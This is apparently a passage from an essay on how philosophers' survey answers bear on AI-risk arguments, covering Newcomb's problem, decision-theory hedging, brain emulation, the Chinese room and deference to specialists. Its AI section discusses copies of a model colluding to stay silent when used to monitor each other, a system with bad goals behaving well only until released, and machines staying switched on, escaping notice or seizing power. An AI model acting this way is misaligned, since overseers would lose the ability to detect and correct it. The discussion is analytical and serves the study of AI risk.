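Philosophers might also have missed relevant work in computer science. Computer scientists study games between programs that can read each other's code, and someone who has to write such a program soon sees the advantage of being predictably cooperative. Shulman guessed that this literature would move new graduate students toward taking one box. But he doubted that it would turn a majority of almost three to one for two boxes, roughly the split among specialists, into a majority of nine to one for one box, roughly the split on LessWrong.

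One reader of his post thought decision theorists might change their minds once someone wrote a good enough account of the theory behind one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares published an account in 2017, but in 2020 decision theorists favoured two-boxing by a wider margin than in 2009. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, because three years is a short time in philosophy and many of those surveyed may not have read the paper.

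Another reader suggested that philosophers were asking which choice is best for someone already standing in front of the boxes, while LessWrong readers were asking which decision theory it is best to have. On the second question, the two groups disagree less than the table suggests. A causal theorist would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor looked at her, if she could, because that would cause the million to be there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky and Soares insist that one-boxing is also the rational choice for someone who has made no such commitment.

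*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post, summarises a review of polls by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who found that groups other than professional philosophers mostly favoured taking one box. When *Scientific American* invited its readers to send in their choices in 1974, 483 of the 652 who replied (74%) chose one box. LessWrong users also favour one box, but by an unusually large margin.

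Some of these one-boxers may have misunderstood the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two new experiments. In the first, most participants took one box. The second did more to rule out the idea that a choice could change the earlier prediction, and most participants took both boxes. If training in decision theory mainly removes this misunderstanding, the specialists' answers deserve more weight. But the misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the confident one-boxers on LessWrong, who had mostly read arguments that do not rely on backwards causation.

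### Bensinger's reply to the specialists

Rob Bensinger drew the opposite lesson from the newer data. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* he called decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem and checked which other fields did better. In the departments comparable to those of 2009, only two of the fields he listed favoured one box: ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, by 41% to 29% among 17 people, and aesthetics, by 29% to 21% among 14. A couple of people changing their minds would have erased the lead in aesthetics.

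He tentatively suggested that specialists in these fields answer more like the general public because they have had less contact with the culture of analytic philosophy. He admitted that this did not fit philosophers of gender, race and sexuality, who strongly favoured taking both boxes.

Bensinger liked decision theorists' answers about time, personal identity and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer, and he did not think they were poor philosophers in general. Their answers about identity also count against one explanation of the dispute, that one-boxers identify with the algorithm they run and two-boxers with their bodies. Of the 18 decision theorists who answered, 67% held that a person's identity over time is psychological and only 17% that it is biological, but most decision theorists take both boxes.

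Bensinger ranks fields by how much money their members would win, which assumes that winning money in this game shows that a choice was rational. Causal theorists deny this. He can reasonably assume it if he finds the arguments for one-boxing conclusive. But a reader who turned to the survey because she couldn't settle the matter herself learns only that a confident person can dismiss the specialists, just as a causal theorist could dismiss LessWrong.

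### When the stakes decide

Fortunately, someone facing the boxes may not need to know who is right. By evidential reasoning, taking both boxes costs $979,000. By causal reasoning, taking one box costs $1,000. If c is the credence that evidential theory is right, and a dollar counts the same under either theory, one-boxing has the higher expected value when:

c × $979,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

This is true whenever c is above about 0.1%, so she would have to be about 99.9% sure that causal theory is right to justify taking both boxes. She should take one box whether her credence in evidential theory is 21%, matching the share of decision theorists who one-box, or 73%, as it would be if the survey had come out the other way.

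The result depends on the amounts of money. Shulman's earlier post, *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, points out that someone with a credence of one in ten in one-boxing theories might take one box when the large prize is 1,000 times the small one, but not when it is twice as large. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 51%, so a credence of 21% would favour taking both boxes and a credence of 73% would favour taking one. It also follows that a philosopher who would take one box need not think evidential theory is correct, and the survey did not ask which theory respondents held.

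William MacAskill argued in 2016 that people should hedge between decision theories in this way. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, supports the idea with two cases. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most of us would leave the gum. In the second, the opaque box may hold a million doses and a stick of gum, and the transparent box holds another million doses. Here it seems reckless to leave the transparent box. In both cases, evidential theory recommends taking one box and causal theory recommends taking two, so neither can explain why our judgment changes. Hedging can, because far more is at stake according to evidential theory in the first case and according to causal theory in the second.

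The usual objection to such calculations is that different theories have no common scale. Someone torn between a theory that counts lives and one that forbids killing has no obvious way to compare a life saved with a rule broken. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories largely avoid this problem. Causal and evidential theorists can agree on how good it is to have $1 million, or to cure someone. They disagree only about which probabilities to multiply that value by, so the expected values they calculate can be compared on the same scale.

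A harder objection to answer is that hedging by expected value is itself a rule for making decisions, so someone unsure about decision theory should presumably be unsure about that rule too. One rival rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory she finds most likely. With a credence of 79% in causal theory, she would take both boxes whatever the stakes. To choose between hedging and its rivals she needs a third rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume in their paper that it has a solution.

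They also admit that it is unclear what "should" means in the advice to hedge. In ethics, a person can distinguish what is morally right from what it is rational to do when unsure about morality. But decision theory is already about what is rational. If causal theory is true, taking both boxes is the rational choice, and it is odd to add that a rational person who doubts this should take only one.

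Even a reader who accepts hedging may worry about how little credence it requires. If the opaque box might hold $1 billion and the transparent box still held $1,000, a credence of about one in a million in evidential theory would be enough to favor taking only the opaque box. The reader could reply that evidential theory deserves even less credence than that, because its advice about the smoking lesion is wrong. But the argument for hedging works equally well with functional decision theory, which agrees with causal theory about smoking, so the reader would have to be nearly certain that functional decision theory is false too.

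The wager in the paper's title extends the argument to people who want to help others. Suppose a transparent box holds one dose of a cure, and a perfect predictor has put ten doses in an opaque box if it expects one-boxing. Nine lives are at stake under evidential theory and one under causal theory, so the threshold credence in evidential theory is 10%. In a very large universe, however, many similar people may face similar choices, and one person's choice is evidence about theirs. If 1,000 people, including her, would all choose the same way, 9,000 lives are at stake under evidential theory. Only one is at stake under causal theory, because her choice has no effect on the others, so the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

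This extension depends on who the similar people are. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who always makes the same choice as the woman and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the good hers do. If his prizes are half the size of hers, he halves the stakes for evidential theory. If the universe had as many evil twins as good ones, all facing equal prizes, the extra stakes would cancel out. In the simple case with one woman and two boxes, the threshold stays at 0.1%.

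### What depends on the answer for AI

For questions about AI, what usually matters is which decision theory a system follows, and it may not follow the correct one.

One such question is whether copies of a system would cooperate without communicating. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two identical reasoners in separate rooms, each of whom can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1 million each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects because defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Evidential and functional reasoners cooperate because they expect their twin to make the same choice.

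This matters to a developer who uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work. If the copies share a goal the developer would not approve of, causal reasoners might still report each other when reporting benefits them. Evidential or functional reasoners might keep quiet because each expects the other to do the same, without exchanging any messages that someone could intercept.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models on games of this kind. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and asked it to choose. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but one of the models defected essentially every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating as the stated similarity rose, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.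 Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was highest, at 70%, when the stated similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at 100%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly because they expected to benefit, and seldom out of concern for the other player. But the reasoning was not always careful. Some models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples for each decision, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

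An agent's decision theory also affects how it treats those who can predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional reasoners resist blackmail, since a blackmailer who can foresee a refusal has no reason to make the threat. That would make a machine harder to manipulate, but also harder for its developers to deter. Suppose a company releases a model only if tests predict that it will behave well afterwards. A causal reasoner with bad goals has no reason to behave well once it is sure it has been released. A functional reasoner might keep behaving well, because the company released it for being the kind of system that does.

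Some research in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, starts from these disputes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) looks for a precise account of what would happen if an agent took each available action. It finds that evidential reasoning fails for a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of the world. That description assigns zero probability to every action the agent will not take, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined. A researcher convinced that causal theory is correct would have less reason to look for a replacement, but might still want to know what machines built on other theories would do.

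Surveys of philosophers are little guide to which decision theory machines will follow, but the machines can be asked directly. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes results from DTBench, a set of 537 questions about problems like Newcomb's. 407 of the questions have correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and the other 130 probe the model's own attitudes. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Kundu and colleagues, found that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to evidential theory. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, found that leading models take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem, the combination that functional theorists recommend.

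More capable language models seem to favor LessWrong's view over the specialists', but this may not be evidence that LessWrong is right, because the models learn from text that includes LessWrong and may be repeating its arguments. Training can also change their answers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on games against a twin. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. The rewards it received caused this change, without any improvement in the arguments for causal decision theory.

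The outline argument for AI risk does not depend on any of this. Its third premise is that most goals give a system reasons to gain power, and causal, evidential and functional theorists can all accept it. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the three theories agree whenever the only events correlated with an agent's action are the ones that action causes. The coffee-fetching machine is such a case. Staying switched on causes it to fetch more coffee, so it has the same reason to stay on under all three theories.

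Decision theory could still change how likely some premises are. Copies that cooperate without communicating would be harder to catch, which bears on the fourth premise, and might overpower people more easily, which bears on the fifth. But a single very capable system could also escape notice or seize power, and so could several that sent each other messages.

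## Physicalism and the possibility of capable machines

The argument for AI risk begins with the premise that people will be able to build very capable machines. The best-known version of the argument does not depend on physicalism, and the performance of AI systems is now much better evidence for the premise than any theory of the mind. Physicalism also seems to support the premise, because if the mind is wholly physical, engineers should be able to reproduce what it does. In 2020, 51.9% of respondents familiar with the question favoured physicalism.

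### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. In 2010, Chalmers set out the argument like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

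"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A nuclear war or a decision to stop the research could prevent such a system from being built.

Chalmers calls the brain a machine because every other organ seems to be a complex system of parts that follow laws, and the brain seems to be one too. He thinks people could emulate it because a simulation can, in principle, match physical processes as closely as one likes.

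The step from emulation to AI depends on what "intelligence" means. Chalmers stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence is entirely a matter of behaviour. If engineers emulate an accountant's brain and the emulation does tax returns as well as she did, it is as intelligent as she was at that task, whether or not it feels anything. This definition is enough for an argument about risk, since a machine that outwits people causes the same harm whether or not it is conscious.

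*Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a page on the Alignment Forum, says that perhaps the most debated premise is that an emulation could be conscious, or that intelligence doesn't depend on consciousness. Neither dispute undermines the argument if it is about behaviour. If intelligent behaviour requires consciousness, an emulation that behaves intelligently is conscious.

Emulating a human brain would be very hard in practice. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, with components worth $1–2 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers to process the tissue. Even a perfect wiring diagram might not be enough. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* discusses evidence that some brain features missing from such a diagram also matter for psychology. The more of these features an emulation has to include, the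 harder it is to make. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, grants that computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computing, makes emulation look feasible in principle, but warns that optimism about emulation may be misplaced.

Emulation also has a limit, because simulating an average brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers therefore expects that superhuman intelligence would need some other method, though emulations running on fast hardware or working in large groups might help find it.

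He also argues from evolution, without relying on copying brains. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. The argument would fail if evolution succeeded only through enormous luck or needed a history too complicated to repeat.

### Dualists who accept the argument and physicalists who reject it

Chalmers is a dualist about consciousness, but he can still regard the brain as a machine. On his view, a complete physical account of the accountant's brain would explain everything she does but not what it is like to be her, and an emulation only has to do what she does.

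A dualist with a stronger view could block the argument by claiming that when a cook snatches his hand from a hot pan, a non-physical pain moves his arm, and that no machine could have anything that does the same job. Chalmers doubts this but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

He also describes a case that suggests engineers could build something that does what a non-physical mind would do. In this case, engineers put an AI in a virtual world and run its mind as a separate program. If the AI examined its simulated body, it would find no brain and would probably become a dualist. Engineers would have built its mind, even though the AI would be right that nothing in the physics of its world explained its choices.

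The survey did not ask whether anything non-physical steers the brain, so nobody knows how many of the 32.1% who favoured non-physicalism would reject the emulation argument. In answer to another question, 24.4% of respondents said that "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness, are metaphysically possible. Philosophers who think so usually imagine zombies behaving just as people do, which suggests that they don't think such behaviour requires consciousness. They could still believe that consciousness helps to steer actual human beings, so this is only weak evidence that they would not reject the argument. But a reader who used 51.9% as the credence that capable machines are possible would treat every non-physicalist, including Chalmers, as an opponent of the argument.

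Physicalists can reject it in several ways. They could agree with the physicist Roger Penrose that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, or with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that it does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer or follow such rules. Engineers could build a device that used the same quantum processes, or a network of simple connected units, like current language models. A physicalist could also think that the brain is too intricate for anyone ever to emulate.

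Ned Block, a physicalist about consciousness, argued that an emulation of the brain might have no mind. His argument is an objection to machine minds and leaves open how well the emulation would perform tasks.

People who hope to copy minds have more reason to assume physicalism than people who hope to copy only behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a technical plan for emulating human brains, and a summary by Shores (2009) lists physicalism among the plan's philosophical assumptions.

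### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against machine understanding in 1980. In the version retold in *The Chinese Room Argument*, a man who knows no Chinese receives questions written in Chinese and uses a set of rules to put together correct answers in Chinese. Whoever reads the answers thinks he knows the language, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding, and he thinks this is all a computer program does. His target was "strong AI", which he defined as the belief that a suitably programmed computer "literally has cognitive states" (quoted in *AI prediction case study 3*).

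In the 2020 survey, 67.1% of those familiar with the case said the room doesn't understand, and 17.8% said it does. The question did not specify whether it was about the man or the whole room. A common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Someone thinking only of the man could accept this reply and still answer "doesn't understand".

The Chinese room thought experiment cannot show that machines will be incapable, whatever the right verdict on it is, because it assumes that the room's answers are good. If people send in chess positions and the rules are good enough, the man in the room will beat them without knowing that he is playing chess.

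Searle nevertheless used the argument to dismiss AI risk in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle granted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane. But he thought a machine could be maliciously motivated only if the malice was real, which would require consciousness.

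Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion and shows that it does not rule out a robot uprising. Searle admitted that a computer program might duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program must contain something that functions as a desire, which Häggström calls a "z-desire" ("z" for zombie). A person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, so a program that duplicates her behaviour can form a z-desire for the same thing. If a person can come to want humanity dead, the program can form a z-desire for that too.

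Chess programs already do something similar on a small scale. They adjust by playing many games against earlier versions of themselves, and can develop habits that no programmer foresaw, such as putting both rooks on the same file in certain positions. Knowing that the program only z-desires to put them there does not help a human opponent.

The Chinese room cannot support a prediction about how machines will behave, because the room behaves exactly like someone who understands. So Searle could not use it to show that a machine without consciousness would never form dangerous goals of its own. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Searle's review with exposing real ambiguities in the concept of mind, but says that the review hardly engages with Bostrom's ideas. This criticism seems right, since by "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction and planning,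 which a machine can have whether or not Searle would call it intelligent.

### How specialists answered

The table compares all respondents to the 2020 survey with those in the 100 departments that resemble the 2009 group, and with two kinds of specialist in those departments. The figures, from PhilPapers and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, exclude people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue. "Uploading" means replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation.

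| Answer (2020, %) | All respondents | Comparable departments | Philosophers of mind there | Philosophers of cognitive science there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism / non-physicalism | 52 / 32 | 59 / 27 | 60 / 26 | 78 / 12 |
| Functionalism about consciousness | 33 | 33 | 38 | 40 |
| Chinese room understands / doesn't | 18 / 67 | 18 / 66 | 15 / 70 | 34 / 50 |
| Some future AI systems are conscious | 39 | 43 | 43 | 50 |
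| Uploading is survival / death | 27 / 54 | 28 / 54 | 34 / 52 | 35 / 51 |

Among all respondents who chose a side, 66.6% of philosophers of mind and 60.8% of other philosophers favoured physicalism. In the comparable departments, philosophers of mind answered almost exactly like their colleagues. Philosophers of cognitive science, who study the mind using psychology, neuroscience and computer science, were much more physicalist, with about 57 in favour and 9 against.

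Even in this group, half said that the Chinese room doesn't understand. Only 44 of them answered that question, while 73 answered the one on physicalism. If the 44 are typical, at least 28% of the group are physicalists who deny that the room understands. Physicalism therefore doesn't settle whether a program can have a mind.

A philosopher can also deny that the room understands without rejecting machine consciousness. Of all respondents, 67.1% said that the room doesn't understand, but only 26.8% rejected or leaned against the view that some future AI systems are conscious. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 40% gave Searle's verdict on the room without ruling out conscious machines. Some may think that a machine could be conscious without understanding anything, or that a robot with eyes and hands would differ from a man with a set of rules.

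### Evidence from the machines

AI systems in 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and complete long software projects with little help. We can therefore know that machines are capable of such work without first deciding whether physicalism is true.

An example with invented numbers shows how this evidence replaces the survey. Suppose that, before any machine had proved an important new theorem, a reader had a credence of 0.52 in physicalism. She thought it 90% likely that machines could prove such theorems if physicalism was true, and 50% likely otherwise. Her overall credence that they could was:

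0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.71

Once she learns that a machine has done it, this credence rises to 1, whatever her credence in physicalism was. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in physicalism should also rise, from 0.52 to about 0.66, because a machine was more likely to do it if physicalism is true. A dualist like Chalmers, who expected capable machines anyway, has much less reason to change his view of the mind.

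The theorems also show that one old objection has little to do with capability. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so is more than a machine. Even if Lucas was right, each machine would only be unable to prove certain specially constructed statements. It could still prove many theorems that no human mathematician had been able to prove.

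The software projects are evidence about another part of the premise, the pursuit of goals. A system that finishes a long project has to divide it into steps, test its work and try something else when a test fails. The program runs even if, as Searle might say, the system only z-wants it to run.

Developers built these systems by training artificial networks on large amounts of data, not by scanning a brain. This is closer to machine learning, another route that Chalmers thought might lead to AI. The emulation argument was useful for showing that capable machines were possible, but it offered little evidence about how or when they would arrive. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

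The premise is about machines capable enough to threaten humanity, so existing systems do not prove all of it. Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check, so success at writing them may not carry over to running a company or winning a war. But whether it does depends on training methods, data, hardware and money, and tests of new systems reveal more about these than philosophers' views on physicalism do. If a dualist thinks that a particular task requires a non-physical mind, engineers can test whether a machine can do it.

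### Where views about the mind still matter

Whether machines can be conscious affects how people should treat them. Chalmers suggests keeping early AI systems in virtual worlds, where people can study them before giving them access to the real world. He says that switching off dangerous systems would be "a form of genocide" if they are conscious. He recommends slowing them down instead, which gives people time to work out what to do without killing anyone. Machine consciousness could therefore make the fourth premise, that people may fail to correct bad goals in time, more likely to be true, because people would have a moral reason not to use the simplest safety measure, switching the systems off.

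Physicalism leaves open which machines could be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system works, so they think a silicon machine organised like a brain could feel pain. Other physicalists think only biological systems can be conscious. A dualist can agree with either group about which systems have experiences. Chalmers, a dualist, thinks functionalists are closer to the truth about this. Functionalism's 33.0% in the survey may therefore understate how many philosophers think machines could be conscious.

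Chalmers argues for this view by imagining that someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying she is conscious. If she ends up with no experiences, they must have either vanished suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while she insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she would stay conscious throughout. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological could still accept the gradual fading. And even if the argument works, it covers only machines organised like a brain, which current language models are not.

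In 2020, about a third of respondents neither favoured nor opposed the view that some future AI systems are conscious. They were much surer about the AI systems that existed then. Only 3.4% thought some of those were conscious, and 82.4% rejected this or leaned against it.

Consciousness also affects the fifth premise, that a machine takeover would be a catastrophe. Suppose machines kill everyone and build a civilisation across the galaxy. If they feel nothing, there will be no one to enjoy what they build. If they are conscious and flourishing, some people will think the outcome is less bad, though it is no better for those who died. Chalmers says replacing humans would plausibly be bad from our point of view. But he thinks there is a case that it would be objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on intelligence and complexity.

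He hopes instead that people will join the machines by uploading their brains and then enhancing them. In the survey, 54.2% said that uploading is death and 27.5% that it is survival. The question assumes that a digital emulation has replaced the brain, so answering "death" does not imply doubt that emulation is possible. Many who gave that answer may think that the emulation would be conscious but would be someone else. If they are right, uploading everyone would be another way of replacing humanity.

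Some of the opposition does seem to be about the digital medium. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that makes a new body out of new matter. Only 40.1% called that death, while 35.2% called it survival. Both machines produce a copy of the original person, but the teletransporter's copy has a biological brain.

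## Whether specialists' answers deserve more weight

Specialists answered some of the questions that bear on AI differently from other philosophers. For example, decision theorists were more likely than other philosophers to favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A reader who uses survey shares as weights has to decide whether to count everyone equally or count specialists' answers more.

The case for giving specialists' answers more weight is that specialists know the arguments best. Decision theorists, for example, have read the objections to each answer to Newcomb's problem and the replies. Many other philosophers do not know the problem well enough to answer the survey question.

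The answers about logic show how specialist knowledge might change philosophers' views. Introductory courses teach classical logic, and 73.2% of non-specialists who chose a side favoured it, but only 54.3% of logicians did. Logicians may know of difficulties that their colleagues have never come across. But students who already doubted classical logic may also have been especially keen to become logicians. That would be a selection effect, a pattern caused by who enters a group rather than by what its members learn there.

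### Theism among philosophers of religion

The survey's most striking gap between specialists and other philosophers is about God. Excluding "other" answers, 77.8% of specialists in philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. These specialists know the arguments about God better than other philosophers do. If that is enough to give their answers extra weight, a reader should become much more confident that God exists. Anyone who defers to decision theorists about Newcomb's problem but not to philosophers of religion about God needs to justify the difference.

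Bourget and Chalmers say there is perhaps a case for giving specialists' answers extra weight where specializing shapes people's views, rather than their views leading them to specialize. But they add that their data do not show the direction of influence, or whether specialists are any closer to the truth.

In 2020, 335 respondents favoured theism and 1,185 favoured atheism, but theists make up 78% of philosophers of religion. If studying the subject changes nobody's mind, theists must be about 12 times as likely as atheists to choose the field. If future philosophers of religion instead start out with the same views as other philosophers, study would have to convert nearly three quarters of the atheists among them, even if no theist became an atheist.

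It is easier to believe that theists choose the field than that people become theists by studying it, since few people want to spend a career on a god they think does not exist. If the second explanation were true, most theists in the field would also remember having been atheists.

### What philosophers of religion remember

In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and how their beliefs had changed. She recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, and analysed 139 replies. Theists made up 61.1% of the sample, and nearly all of them were Christians. Among respondents who were either theists or atheists, 77% were theists, almost the same share as in the 2020 survey.

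When asked why they had specialised in religion, 43.9% of respondents mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience, and a third mentioned philosophical interest. Some gave several reasons. Only 7.2% said they wanted to defend or spread their faith.

Seventeen people had lost a religious belief and 13 had gained one. De Cruz gives the current position of most of these people: 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. Without these changes, the sample would have contained 86 theists instead of 85, so conversions do not explain why theists are so common in the field.

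The same numbers can seem to support either side. More than a third of the atheists and agnostics had once believed, while only 13% of the theists had once been atheists or agnostics, which seems to suggest that study leads people away from God. But only about 32 people in the sample had started without belief, and 11 of them (34%) became theists. Of the roughly 86 who started as believers, 12 (14%) became atheists or agnostics. A theist could cite these rates as evidence that the arguments favour theism, though she would have to allow for people who converted first and took up philosophy of religion because of it.

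The study could also miss some effects of learning. A philosopher of religion who loses his faith and moves to philosophy of physics does not appear in the sample. Those who do appear may misremember what changed their minds. De Cruz expects philosophers to understate influences such as upbringing, because they like to think that arguments guide them.

Knowing the arguments may not change a person's mind. Twenty respondents put their religion ahead of their philosophy, and one said he would "redo my sums" if philosophy contradicted the plain meaning of Scripture. Nine put philosophy first. De Cruz also cites studies in which theists responded more favourably to arguments for God's existence, and atheists to arguments against it. *Great minds do not think alike* reports that less reflective thinking predicted belief in God even among philosophers, and that differences in education only partly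 explained such links.

De Cruz does not think that self-selection alone obliges a philosopher of religion to doubt his views. She relies on the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that people should become less confident only if learning about an influence on their beliefs gives them independent reason to think they are mistaken. A Christian upbringing may explain why a philosopher took up the subject without showing that he reasons badly about it.

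That may be a good defence of the individual philosopher, but someone reading the survey needs to know whether agreement among specialists is evidence for their view. Suppose 95% of a band's fan club think it is the best band in the country. Each member may have excellent reasons, but an outsider learns almost nothing about the music from the 95% figure, since people joined the club because they liked the band.

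### How to tell learning from selection

Researchers would do better to record students' views before their first philosophy course and ask them again during and after their training. If selection explains the gap, future philosophers of religion will differ from their classmates at the start. If learning explains it, the difference will develop later. The researchers would also have to keep track of people who left the field.

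People who change fields offer another test. If an epistemologist becomes a theist before moving into philosophy of religion, that suggests selection, whereas if she becomes one afterwards, learning is more likely. Some philosophers answered both PhilPapers surveys, so the organisers could check whether those who took up a new field moved toward its typical views. But very few of them are likely to have moved into any one field.

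A cruder method is to compare graduate students with faculty in the same field. In 2009, theism appears to have been more common among graduate students specialising in religion than among faculty specialists in the 99 selected departments, and moral realism more common among graduate students in meta-ethics than among the faculty specialists. If study produced these views, they should be more common among faculty, who have studied for longer.

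This comparison favours selection, but it is flawed because the students could come from any university, while the faculty worked in leading departments, where theists are rarer than in the profession as a whole. A theist with a new PhD may also take a job at a religious college outside that group. Thirty per cent of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions.

Even clear evidence that training changes people's views would not show that it brings them closer to the truth. De Cruz cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic ones, such as "it is raining", while most Harvard graduate students rejected it. If both groups learned their view in graduate school, then training gave at least one of them a false view.

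### Training, nationality and temperament

Where someone went to graduate school has no obvious bearing on whether a philosophical view is true. The surveys have found that philosophers' answers also correlate with several other characteristics of this kind. For *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson asked 314 philosophers, most of them professors, the 2009 PhilPapers questions and also asked about their personality, health, habits and experiences.

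The table combines some of their results with correlations from the 2020 PhilPapers survey. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Characteristic | Position | Correlation | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD from the United States | Moral realism | 0.13 | PhilPapers 2020 |
| PhD from Europe | Moral realism | −0.14 | PhilPapers 2020 |
| European nationality | Moral realism | −0.12 | PhilPapers 2020 |
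| Use of psychedelic drugs | Moral realism | −0.21 | Yaden and Anderson |
| Interest in numerical information | Physicalism | 0.20 | Yaden and Anderson |
| Right-leaning politics | Physicalism | −0.22 | Yaden and Anderson |
| Religious experience | Physicalism | −0.45 | Yaden and Anderson |
| Religious experience | Theism | 0.63 | Yaden and Anderson |

Yaden and Anderson tested so many combinations that some were bound to look significant by chance, so they applied a strict correction. After the correction, no correlation with age, gender, ethnicity or the five standard personality traits remained significant, and neither did any correlation with answers about Newcomb's problem or moral motivation. But in a sample of 314, correlations weaker than about 0.19 would not reach significance under this correction, so some may have been missed.

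For comparison, they give a correlation of 0.14 between taking ibuprofen and pain relief, and 0.40 between adults' height and weight. The correlations in the table are closer to the ibuprofen figure, except for those involving religious experience.

Correlations of this size usually do little to undermine a view. For example, if we treat having an American PhD and accepting moral realism as yes-or-no matters, a correlation of 0.13 between them means that about 75% of American-trained philosophers who take a side are realists, compared with about 62% of the rest. If American training has no bearing on the truth and accounts for the whole difference, a reader could correct for it by using 62% instead of the overall 70%. The correction is worth making, but most philosophers would still be realists.

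The correlations also do not show what causes what. Taking psychedelics might weaken someone's belief in objective morality, or people who already doubt objective morality might be more willing to take illegal drugs. Either way, a correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers about moral realism.

The correlation between religious experience and theism is much larger, at 0.63, but the experience may bear on whether theism is true. Some religious experiences may be genuine perceptions of God if God exists, and a philosopher who has had one then has evidence that her colleagues lack, whereas if God does not exist, the experience has misled her. A reader would have to decide whether God exists before deciding how far to discount her answer. Yaden and Anderson also note that the link is partly definitional, since calling an experience religious can already imply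 religious belief.

Yaden and Anderson, in *The prejudices of philosophers*, say they do not doubt that philosophers reach their views mostly by weighing arguments impartially. The small correlations are compatible with that but do not establish it. Many small influences could add up, and a correlation can reveal only influences that vary among respondents. If nearly every philosopher absorbed the same mistaken assumption from the same textbooks, its effect would not show up in the table.

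### Meta-ethicists, decision theorists and philosophers of mind

A good reason to trust decision theorists more than philosophers of religion is that decision theorists are less likely to have chosen their field to suit a view they already held. Hardly anyone has a view about Newcomb's problem before university, whereas many people form views about God in childhood and care deeply about them.

But much less selection would be needed to explain decision theorists' answers. Two-boxers would have to be only about 2.7 times as likely as one-boxers to become decision theorists, compared with the factor of 12 for theists in philosophy of religion. This could happen even if everyone first met the problem in class. One student might find the case for two-boxing compelling and write a thesis on it, while another might think one-boxing is obviously right, get frustrated with the literature and go into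 computer science. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend one-boxing, work outside academic philosophy.

Decision theorists also differ from their colleagues on questions that have little to do with Newcomb's problem. For example, they are somewhat more likely to favour capitalism over socialism, with a correlation of 0.15. They may have picked this up from economists, who also study rational choice, or people who already lean that way may be more likely to enter decision theory.

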